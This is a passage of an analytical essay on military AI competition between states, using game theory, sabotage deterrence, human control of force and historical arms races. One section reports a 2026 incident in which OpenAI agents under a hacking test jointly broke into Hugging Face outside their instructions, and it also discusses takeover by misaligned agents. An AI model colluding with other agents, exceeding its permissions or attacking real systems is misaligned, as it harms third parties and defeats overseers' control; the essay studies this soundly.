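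The two authors conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine, compared with two in three for the stag hunt in the first section.

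But *The Manhattan Trap* also gives an example in which a rational government races. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% risk that China builds it if the United States holds back. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it should go ahead, even though losing control might kill everyone. Restraint becomes the better choice only if an agreement lowers the risk of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

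Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind and revise two of them:

| What one side gets | On the racers' view | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 3 | 3 |
| **It races alone** | 4 | 3 |
| **Both race** | 2 | 1 |
| **It alone holds back** | 0 | 0 |

On this view, the payoff from a shared race is lower because of the added risk of catastrophe, and the payoff from racing alone is lower because the winner might not dominate anyone. A decisive advantage may require a lead of many generations of AI, and rivals could narrow the gap by stealing the leader's model or training their own on its answers.

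They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but in the revised table it is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Holding back is better only if it makes the rival less likely to race, which they argue it does. Suppose Sudland will race with probability 0.8 if Norland races and 0.4 if Norland holds back. Norland then gets an average payoff of 1.4 from racing and 1.8 from holding back. They don't say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

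Rendall and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the United States and China. They see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and fear that American talk of a race could start one. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise think that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

The most serious argument on the other side is that a big lead gives a country time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should get well ahead and then use part of its lead to make AI safe. The model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this, since Norland took full precautions whenever its lead was at least 1. But the model assigns the lead at random, whereas a real government would have to build its lead while its rival watched. If Norland sped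 up, Sudland could speed up too, steal Norland's work or attack, and Norland might never get the lead it needed to be cautious.

### Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that rivals could stop each other from racing by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it may soon exist between the major powers even if no one designs it. They deny advocating attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible measures in order of escalation, from cyberattacks and corrupting a rival's model to destroying its data centres or chip supplies. For the threat to work, each side must be able to see what the other is building and to damage it.

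If this worked, it would ease both dilemmas. Norland couldn't gain by rushing, so it would lose little by stopping to check its own agents.

However, it could recreate the security dilemma around data centres. Norland has good reasons to protect its computers from thieves and terrorists. But the same guards and software would keep out Sudland's saboteurs, so Sudland might see them as preparation for a bid for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if defences against hacking and covert sabotage became very good, missiles would be the only threat left. Sudland might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed Norland was training its most advanced AI there.

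Easy sabotage would create its own problem by making attacks more common. In the previous section's example, a preventive war made sense for Sudland only if the chance of being crushed was above 30%. If a cyberattack could remove the same danger with a sixth of the harm to Sudland, Sudland should launch one whenever the chance was above 5%. Norland might retaliate for any of these attacks.

The arrangement might not last either. As algorithms improve, developers may be able to build dangerous AI without huge data centres, leaving saboteurs without an obvious target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore see sabotage as a way to buy time, and they can't say whether it carries a higher risk of nuclear war than a race would. States might also not carry out their most serious threats. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed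 rival over activity that looks harmless, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, a group of OpenAI's agents acted together outside their instructions and broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

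Rendall and colleagues cite both reports as part of their evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The incident also shows that agents can break rules together. This should worry a government that runs a thousand agents and relies on their mistakes being independent or on some agents reporting the others.

The incident is much weaker evidence about agents that command weapons. OpenAI was testing these agents' ability to attack computers, whereas an air-defence agent would have different training, tighter limits on what it could reach and, ideally, officers watching it. Breaking a rule to earn a reward is also very different from wanting to survive or take power. The incident doesn't show that Norland's agents would turn on Norland or side with Sudland's, and it can't show how often agents behave like this. But these agents broke the rules meant to constrain them,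 and an army would also be relying on rules to constrain its agents.

### If the agents did what their principals wanted

AI companies often reply that the solution is alignment, which means making AI systems act as their users or designers intend. If they succeeded, Norland would no longer need to fear its own agent, but it would still have to worry about Sudland.

Solving alignment would be a great improvement, but ordinary rivalry would still be dangerous. In the earlier example, neither government delegated because the agents were unreliable, but both faced a prisoner's dilemma again once the agents were reliable. Solving alignment could therefore start a race that distrust of the agents had prevented.

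Alignment also leaves some dangers that don't come from Sudland. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, and alignment by itself removes only takeover by agents with the wrong goals. A small group could still use obedient agents to seize power, a frightened rival could start a preventive war, and a series of smaller disruptions could wear a society down until it collapsed. People could also hand over control bit by bit, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, because their argument doesn't depend on agents disobeying.

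Rivals have a reason to help each other with alignment, since no state benefits if its enemy loses control of a powerful AI. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Norland would be safer if Sudland's agent never fired by mistake, but Norland might still hesitate to share its alignment methods, because an agent that reliably follows orders is also a better weapon.

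## The view that people will go on deciding, and that "arms race" is the wrong name

If Norland's government fears its own agent, it has a good reason not to put the agent in charge. People who hold the fifth view expect governments to keep the important decisions for themselves for that reason. They often add that "arms race" is a bad description of what governments are doing with AI. Either claim could be true without the other. Norland and Sudland could race to buy drones while officers approved every attack, or they could hand their air defences to agents without raising their budgets.

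### Why leaders want to keep control of force

Suppose Sudland's navy fires on a Norland patrol boat. Norland's prime minister might want to sink a ship in return, call an ally or pretend that nothing happened, and she may not know which until the next morning. An AI agent with authority to retaliate would take that choice away from her. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that leaders avoid giving up such choices. He thinks some warnings about AI and nuclear war depend on the assumption that governments would ignore their own interest in controlling escalation.

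The other reason is that armies prefer reliable weapons. They already use plenty of software with security holes, but Horowitz argues that such software works well until somebody hacks it, whereas an algorithm can also fail by itself, because its makers had too little data or its users applied it to the wrong problem. Nuclear early warning is an extreme case, because there is too little data on real nuclear attacks to train a system and its makers would have to use simulated ones.

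Some evidence suggests that armed forces think this way. In 2022 the Pentagon promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2016 the general in charge of America's bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, especially for nuclear missions. Horowitz also cites a survey from about a decade ago, in which soldiers calling for air support preferred an aircraft with a pilot to a drone with identical capabilities.

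This caution can be a mistake. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available, which probably hurt their army. Horowitz calls this a trust gap. He expects armies to trust a new technology too much at first and then too little, until experience corrects them. Trusting a good warning system too little could be dangerous. If a leader has fifteen minutes to respond to a launch, software that confirms it in one minute instead of six gives her fourteen minutes to think instead of nine.

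The case for human control is strongest for nuclear weapons and gets weaker as weapons get cheaper, since an army that loses one drone in ten to bad software can buy more. Even some nuclear powers have been tempted by automation. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that, by most accounts, would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an unmanned underwater vehicle that would carry a large nuclear weapon. Horowitz suggests that countries that feel highly vulnerable, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, may find automation more tempting than the United States does.

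Leaders who want obedience may also have reason to prefer machines. Autocrats often distrust their own armed forces, and a ruler who fears a coup might prefer an agent that follows orders to a general who might not. If agents came to seem more obedient than officers, the desire for control that now keeps people in command could lead rulers to replace them with agents. Horowitz himself says it is too early to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

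### Whether it is an arms race

Scharre argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race, partly because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. An army can use it to translate documents, predict when a truck will break down or guide a missile. Norland can count Sudland's missiles and build more in response, but it can't count Sudland's AI or say clearly what having twice as much would mean.

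His other argument was that the United States was spending too little on military AI for a country in an all-out race. He cited an outside estimate that the Pentagon had budgeted about $5 billion for AI research in 2020, less than 1% of its total budget.

In its budget request for the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon gave autonomy its own heading for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion. Most of the money was for aircraft, boats and other vehicles, many of which need little AI, so comparing this request with the earlier figure doesn't give a growth rate.

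Total American defence spending looks less normal. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, urged Congress to pass another $350 billion, according to Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*. That is about a third of a budget of roughly $1 trillion, though it isn't specific to AI. China's published defence budget grew by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, close to its pace in earlier years, but the published figure leaves out some military spending and doesn't show how much goes to AI. Scharre's claim about spending was reasonable in 2021 but is weaker now for the United States, and the published budgets aren't enough to settle it for either country.

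There is better evidence that the rivals are responding to each other. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is partly a response to China's rapid military build-up, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Kempkey and colleagues go further, saying that arms race dynamics are "already observable". They also say that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are exchanging military knowledge. But countries can learn from each other's wars without building up unusually fast.

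Scharre's first argument works less well for drones, because drones can be counted. Hegseth wants large numbers of cheap autonomous systems alongside expensive weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). If Norland and Sudland each doubled their drone fleets every year because the other had, they would be in an ordinary arms race, no matter how much of the flying the software did.

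The security dilemma can operate without an arms race, since a single software update could make Norland safer and Sudland less safe at almost no cost. Scharre also worried that people who believed they were in a race would cut corners on testing, so calling the situation an arms race could itself do harm.

### What armies had delegated by December 2026

American policy does not require a person to approve every attack. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it fields them. The deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent, so the review is easiest to skip when fear of a rival is greatest.

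On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reported that it would be America's twelfth combatant command. Two weeks later, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service will add its own component command. The new command is separate from the similarly named body that U.S. Southern Command, the regional command for Latin America, described in *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

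MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the new command is about a year off and that Hegseth, in a memo released after the speech, told the Pentagon's office for unmanned systems to prepare for it through an effort called Project Agincourt. The plans that MeriTalk and Military Times describe cover how the Pentagon buys and tests autonomous systems and trains people to use them. Neither account mentions a change in who approves an attack.

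But these plans make it harder to do the careful testing that Horowitz relies on. Project Agincourt will use realistic exercises and, when possible, combat to decide which systems to expand. The January strategy also requires the Pentagon to give its forces the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, GovCIO Media reports. That may not leave enough time to find out whether a system is reliable, even if the military values reliability.

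Hegseth drew his main lesson from Ukraine, where he thinks success depends more on adapting quickly than on any one type of drone. Jamming has pushed both armies there towards autonomy. When it cuts the link between a drone and its operator, software can steer the drone over the last stretch to a target the operator has already chosen. The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia apparently chose the specific target itself. But remote control was still the norm at the end of 2025, and there is no good public evidence that either army has let an agent plan an offensive.

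Chinese strategists expect war to become "intelligentized", with AI in command systems as well as in weapons. In 2022 the Communist Party called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. At the United Nations, China has supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but in 2018 it defined them very narrowly, as weapons that, among other things, cannot be stopped once started. An air-defence agent with an off switch would not meet that definition, even if nobody had time to use the switch. The Party also insists on absolute command of the army, which gives it a strong reason to keep people in charge. But Xi Jinping has removed many senior generals, so a Chinese leader might come to trust software more than officers.

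Headquarters have probably changed more than weapons have. The January strategy set up seven projects, including swarms and agents for managing battles, according to the Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*. The department is developing its targeting agents with its Pacific and Southern Commands, among others. Breaking Defense reports that the AI models on the department's own platform will eventually handle information at every classification level. An officer could then ask the same system to interpret secret intelligence, draft a plan and compare it with the alternatives.

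In terms of the four degrees of delegation, armed forces now use agents widely for advice. They let software act without a veto only in narrow cases, such as missile defence and the last part of a drone's flight. No government has publicly let an agent choose the aims of a war. The sceptics are therefore right about the largest decisions so far. But they also claim that people will go on deciding, and what armies do in 2026 can't show what armies will do once the agents are better.

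### The Trump-Xi understanding

On 20 November 2026, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on limits to military AI when they met in Shenzhen the day before. Bessent leads US relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. If he described the agreement accurately, the two most important military powers in AI both say that people should keep making the decisions.

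It is hard to tell what Trump and Xi agreed, because Bessent described it in three ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as first saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. He then said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

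These versions would affect Norland very differently. Under the first, an officer would have to take part every time the air-defence agent fired an interceptor. Under the second, the agent could fire at single drones by itself, but not conduct a large attack. Under the third, a general could approve an offensive and then leave the agent to run it for three weeks. "Involved" is also a weak word, since an officer who told the agent which district to search for targets was involved in whatever it then hit.

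China's official account is more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account presents this as Xi's statement, not as an agreement between the two leaders, and does not mention military decisions. The two governments also use different names for the technology, although China's foreign ministry said in September that it respected the American term, according to a Chinese news report by 羊城派, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026).

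Neither government appears to have published a text of the understanding. Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* notes that Bessent left it unclear whether there was a written mechanism or a schedule for further talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that, a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Nobody has said what makes an action "major".

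The statement Joe Biden and Xi made in November 2024 was narrower and much clearer. The White House said both leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary echoed the point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

| | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Trump and Xi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
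| **Where the American wording comes from** | A White House statement | A television interview with Bessent |
| **What people must do** | Control the decision | Be "involved" |
| **Which decisions** | The use of nuclear weapons | Any military decision, or only "major" ones |
| **China's official account** | Echoes the point | Calls for human control of AI in general |
| **Announced means of checking** | None | None |

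The 2024 statement covers a decision that is unmistakably major and that governments almost never face. The 2026 understanding would matter more if it held, because it applies to ordinary war, but it is much easier to get around. If Norland's agent makes 5,000 small attacks in a week, none of them may be a major action, but together they could amount to an offensive that no person approved. Both pledges are very hard to verify.

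The understanding still gives the sceptics some support, because leaders who expected to gain a lot by delegating major operations would have less reason to say they oppose it. But they give up little by making the promise while their agents are not ready for such work, and they could drop it later without breaking a published text.

### When approval becomes a formality

The most serious objection to this view is that people can keep the authority to decide but stop using it. Suppose Norland's targeting agent recommends 1,000 strikes a day and checking each one carefully takes five minutes. One officer on an eight-hour shift has 29 seconds for each recommendation, so checking them all properly would take eleven officers. Norland can keep real human judgment in this kind of work if it pays for the extra ten, but it will be tempted to save their salaries and strike sooner. Hiring more officers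 doesn't help with interceptors, because the missile will arrive before any of them has finished checking.

Something like the one-officer version may already have happened. In 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine about an AI system called Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The army disputed the account and said its analysts examined targets independently. If the officers were right, the human in the loop contributed very little to the decision.

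More time may not be enough, because people tend to trust machines over their own judgment, which psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. The people without the aid did better. Those who had it missed events when it failed to alert them, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, completely reliable indicators.

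That experiment dates from the 1990s. A 2024 study by Lauren Kahn and Horowitz tested 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that people with little knowledge and experience of AI were more likely to be overconfident in it. This is encouraging in one way, because armies can train people. But the participants were members of the public, and neither experiment can show how a tired commander would treat an agent that had been right for six months.

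The Pentagon's 30-day rule could make training less effective. An officer might spend half a year learning where one model tends to go wrong, then get a new one with different faults. Horowitz expects people's trust in a technology to match its reliability once they have experience with it, but frequent replacements could keep officers from gaining much experience with any one model. He also points out that slightly too much distrust can be useful when the machine is looking for missile attacks.

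An army could test whether its officers were still deciding by planting errors among the agent's recommendations. In an exercise, Norland could include 100 strikes on obvious hospitals and friendly units among 10,000 recommendations. Officers who refused 90 of the 100 would be doing their job, but if they refused only five, the agent would be making the decisions, even if regulations assigned them to the officers. The share of all recommendations that officers refuse is a poor guide, since officers who refuse 1% may be supervising an excellent agent or may not be checking.

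Outsiders rarely see the results of such exercises, but they could look for other signs that people have stopped deciding. An army might approve far more strikes than its officers had time to read about, or buy weapons for general use that nobody could recall after launch. Inquiries into mistaken attacks might repeatedly find that the officer had no information except the agent's own summary. Together, these signs would be strong evidence that people had stopped deciding in the part of the army where they appeared, though none would prove that this had happened everywhere.

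The signs would be different at the top of government, because a cabinet has more time than a duty officer. If Norland's ministers always chose from three plans that the agent had written, the agent would have ruled out every other plan before the meeting began. Norland could test how much this mattered by switching the agent off for a week-long exercise. If the general staff could no longer produce a workable plan of its own, the ministers would still have the right to reject the agent's advice but nothing to replace it with.

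## What past arms races show, and where the comparison fails

No government has yet let an AI agent run a whole war, so the evidence about how arms races end comes from races in which people made the decisions. Some ended in war, some faded when one side ran short of money, and a few stopped by agreement. How well this evidence applies to AI agents depends partly on whether human judgement determined how those races ended.

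### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model follows the arms of two countries, *x* and *y*, over time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a country's arms are growing. Let *x* be Norland's arms and *y* Sudland's. The term *ky* is Norland's reaction to Sudland's arms, so *k* is large if Norland is easily alarmed. The term *ax* is restraint, because the more arms Norland has, the more its taxpayers resent the expense. Richardson called this fatigue. The last term, *g*, is Norland's grievance. If it is positive, Norland arms even against an unarmed neighbour, and it is negative if Norland is content. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* are the corresponding constants for Sudland.

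Suppose *a* and *b* are 2 and the other four numbers are 1. If each country has 1 unit of arms, Norland's arms grow at 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so nothing changes. Two unarmed countries would build up to 1 unit each and stop, and two countries with 5 each would come down to 1. If *k* and *l* are 3 instead, countries that start with 1 unit each add arms at a rate of 2 a year. The rate rises as they build, and after three years they have about 39 units each.

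The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* show that the race settles down if *ab* is greater than *kl*. This condition doesn't include the grievances, *g* and *h*. If *g* and *h* are −1, both countries are content, but if *k* and *l* are 3, they will still race without limit when each starts with more than 1 unit. The model describes the security dilemma algebraically, and Richardson suspected that much of what people call aggression is really defensiveness.

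If Norland and Sudland did everything ten times as fast, all six numbers would rise tenfold and both countries would still settle at 1, only sooner. But raising the reactions without raising restraint can remove the stable point. Applying this to AI agents is an inference, since Richardson was describing people and nobody has measured these numbers for an agent. But an agent could order a reply to each new Sudland missile within the day, while the parliament that might object to the cost still met once a year.

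Even a uniform speed-up is safe only if information arrives faster too. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, add a lag between a change in arms and the response to it. By their formula, the stable example remains stable with a lag of up to π/6 years, or a little over six months. With a longer lag, each side responds to an outdated situation, and arms swing ever more widely around 1. If every rate is ten times higher, the longest lag that preserves stability drops to 19 days. An agent that rearmed quickly on month-old intelligence could therefore upset a balance that slower ministers would have kept. The equations describe arms levels and don't model the decision to start a war, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that beyond some reaction time peace is impossible even if both sides want it.

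Richardson tested his model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary before the First World War. He estimated that goodwill between the two alliances would have offset about £195 million of their spending. The second row below gives their spending above that amount.

| £ million | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Combined defence budgets** | 199.2 | 204.8 | 214.9 | 238.7 | 289.0 |
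| **Amount above 195** | 4.2 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 43.7 | 94.0 |

The excess slightly more than doubled every year, as it should in a runaway race. But Richardson had only five years of budgets and had chosen the £195 million to fit them. Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that budgets can also grow like this for domestic reasons, such as a powerful arms industry, without either side reacting to the other. Later researchers have found few pairs of countries whose spending follows stable equations of this kind. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to from 1962 until about 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers.

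Richardson said his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". So they might fit some software better than they fitted governments. If Norland told a simple program to match Sudland missile for missile, a single term in his equations would fully describe the program's behavior. A more capable agent might see where the race was going and advise against it, if its instructions allowed it to.

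### Whether arms races lead to war

Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, wrote after the war that great armaments lead inevitably to war. The peacemakers of 1919 agreed, according to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, but the 1930s seemed to prove Grey wrong, because Britain, France and the United States had failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan. Political scientists later tried to settle the question by counting cases.

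In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) looked at 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, he estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing and multiplied the two rates. He counted a high product as an arms race. He found that disputes after an arms race nearly always became wars and that the others almost never did.

Critics objected to both his cases and his measure. A world war has many pairs of enemies, so counting each pair separately lets one war contribute many cases. The product he used can also be high when one side is arming very fast and the other barely arming. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Diehl (1983) changed the coding, required a build-up on both sides and examined disputes from 1816 to 1970. Most of the effect disappeared, and 10 of the 13 wars in his sample had no arms race before them. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*,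 Sample (1997) then tried several measures on several sets of disputes. The link was positive and statistically significant every time, even without the disputed pairs from the world wars. Her figures below use Diehl's own measure on a larger set of disputes.

| | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| **Wallace** | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
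| **Diehl** | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| **Sample** | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Sample's figures are the most believable of the three. They suggest that a dispute is about three times as likely to become a war if the two sides have been in an arms race, but that even then most disputes don't become wars.

It is harder to tell whether arms races cause wars. Governments also arm because they expect to fight, and in those cases the quarrel may cause both the race and the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests that could distinguish a direct link from an indirect or spurious one, and researchers still disagree about how much of the link long-standing rivalry explains. All three samples also consist only of disputes, so they omit any arms race that didn't lead to one, perhaps because the weapons deterred both sides.

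In the more recent *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro find that higher military spending doesn't raise the risk of conflict in the short run and slightly lowers it in the long run, but makes the wars that do happen deadlier. This contradicts Sample less than it seems to, because Sample studied pairs of rivals arming together, while they study spending in general, and the fall in conflict comes mainly from less fighting inside countries. But they also find less conflict between pairs of states, which is evidence for deterrence.

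All of these results use poor data. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Arms*, warn that missing and incorrect figures for military spending cast doubt on existing findings. The problem would be worse for AI, because software updates can cost very little.

A later model of arming by Fearon suggests why the record is mixed. Rivals may keep arming until neither could gain by attacking, or they may fight at the start because reaching that point would cost too much. The first outcome is more likely when technology favours defence and the states are less eager for territory. If one rival is richer or greedier than the other, the same race can end in either peace or war.

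### Battleships and railway timetables

In 1898 Germany began to build a battle fleet under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz. Britain's policy was to keep a navy as large as the next two combined. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made every older battleship obsolete, including its own, and let Germany start again almost level. In 1909 the British government suspected that Germany was secretly building faster than it admitted. After a public campaign, it approved eight of the new ships in a single year instead of four. Germany did not have the huge fleet in 1912 that the Admiralty had predicted.

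Germany couldn't keep this up. Its generals also wanted money, because the French and Russian armies were growing, and by 1912 they were prevailing over the navy in the contest for funds. Talks with Britain failed that year, partly because Germany demanded a promise of neutrality, but early in 1913 Tirpitz indicated that he could accept about ten battleships to Britain's sixteen. The naval race had faded without a treaty or a battle, through what Richardson called fatigue.

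The end of the Anglo-German naval race didn't bring peace, because the rivalry moved elsewhere. Germany's total defence budget rose from £68.2 million in 1912 to £95.4 million in 1913, largely to expand the army. The race had also helped to push Britain towards France and Russia. Exhaustion can stop rivals from building one kind of weapon while they remain enemies. If Norland and Sudland ran out of money for interceptors, their agents might recommend a cheaper weapon.

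People were in charge throughout the 1914 crisis and had days to think, unlike in a flash war. Tsar Nicholas II ordered general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm II, and ordered it again the next day under pressure from his ministers and generals. On 1 August Wilhelm heard, wrongly, that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that it couldn't be done. The army's plan sent most of its troops west through Belgium on a detailed railway timetable, and in 1913 the staff had stopped updating its plan for a war in the east.

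In 1914, human slowness and second thoughts delayed events by about a day. Both emperors hesitated, but plans that other people had made long before left them with few choices. Historians disagree about how far the mobilization timetables trapped the leaders. Some think that the governments in Berlin and Vienna wanted a war, or were at least willing to risk one, and would have found a way. On either reading, having people in command didn't prevent the war, which is a reason to doubt that keeping people in charge is enough to keep the peace.

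Delegation might even have improved this crisis. After the war, a general from the German railway staff insisted that the trains could have gone east. An agent able to work out a new timetable overnight would have given Wilhelm the choice that Moltke said he didn't have. But it would have helped only if its makers had asked for flexible plans, because an agent that had spent years perfecting one plan would have resisted changing it, as Moltke did.

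### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. American intelligence soon predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of such missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this overestimate by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in the 1960 election.

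The missile gap was in America's favour. In September 1961, using photographs from the new Corona satellites, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By the time the estimate fell, the air force, the contractors and Congress all expected a big programme, and better information did little to stop it.

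In Richardson's model, a bad estimate can make an arms race much worse, because each country reacts to the arms it thinks the other has. In the stable example, where both countries settle at 1, if Norland believes Sudland has three times as many weapons as it does, Norland settles at 5 and Sudland at 3. If Sudland also makes the same mistake about Norland, each country's effective reaction rises from 1 to 3 and the race never settles.

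The satellites corrected the American estimate within about four years. They could do so because a missile that size needs a launch pad, a railway line and a crew. Norland has no comparable way to see how good Sudland's agents are, so an "agent gap" could last much longer than the missile gap did. Sudland would also have the same reasons to boast about its agents that Khrushchev had to boast about his missiles.

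### False alarms

In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers at the American warning centre, and they showed a massive Soviet attack. A faulty computer chip caused another false alarm the following June. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

The most famous false alarm came in the early hours of 26 September 1983, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a malfunction. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new, and the ground radars confirmed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably triggered the warnings.

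Petrov's case shows the value of someone whose job includes distrusting the machine, though no one can know whether he saved the world, as people often say. He couldn't launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have had the same doubts. According to the Arms Control Association, a human "in the loop" of nuclear command has historically meant someone who checks the warning data and deals with faults, as well as someone who makes the final decision. Current promises of human control usually mention only the final decision.

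An agent could have reasoned as Petrov did. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, and the satellites raise a false alarm one night in 1,000. An alarm then has only about a 1% chance of being real, and an agent that knew these figures would have called it false. But if a crisis raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 100, the same alarm would have a 91% chance of being real. The conclusion depends on a guess about politics that nobody can reliably put into numbers for an officer or an agent. Petrov also took into account that his engineers had built the system in a hurry, a fact they were unlikely to have programmed into it.

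Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, fears that AI will give commanders less time for this kind of judgement and leave them choosing from a list of options that an algorithm has written. He thinks keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not enough, and wants the nuclear powers to discuss automated firebreaks, which would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear use even when people had no time to step in.

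Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating without the leadership, shows that automation can also give leaders more time to decide. By most accounts it entered service in the mid-1980s, and leaders would switch it on only in a crisis. Once triggered, it would let a few officers in a deep bunker launch rockets that would fly over the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. The designers reportedly considered removing those officers too, but the Soviet Union kept them.

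A leader who trusted Perimeter had less reason to fire on a doubtful warning, because Soviet missiles would still launch in retaliation if the warning proved true. That made it easier to wait, as Petrov had. But the Soviets kept Perimeter secret, so it could do little to deter American planners who hoped to prevent retaliation by killing the Soviet leadership.

### Two treaties and how rivals checked them

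Coe and Dalton (2023) observe that states have rarely tried to limit arming comprehensively. Major powers tried between the world wars, and the superpowers tried early in the Cold War. Limits on particular weapons have been easier to agree on, and two of them show what made restraint possible.

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to keep their battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. They scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships and mostly stopped building new ones for a decade. The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because a battleship took years to build in one of a few well-known shipyards, and foreign naval attachés were almost certain to notice it. American codebreakers were also reading Tokyo's instructions to the Japanese delegates, so the United States knew how small a share Japan would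 accept.

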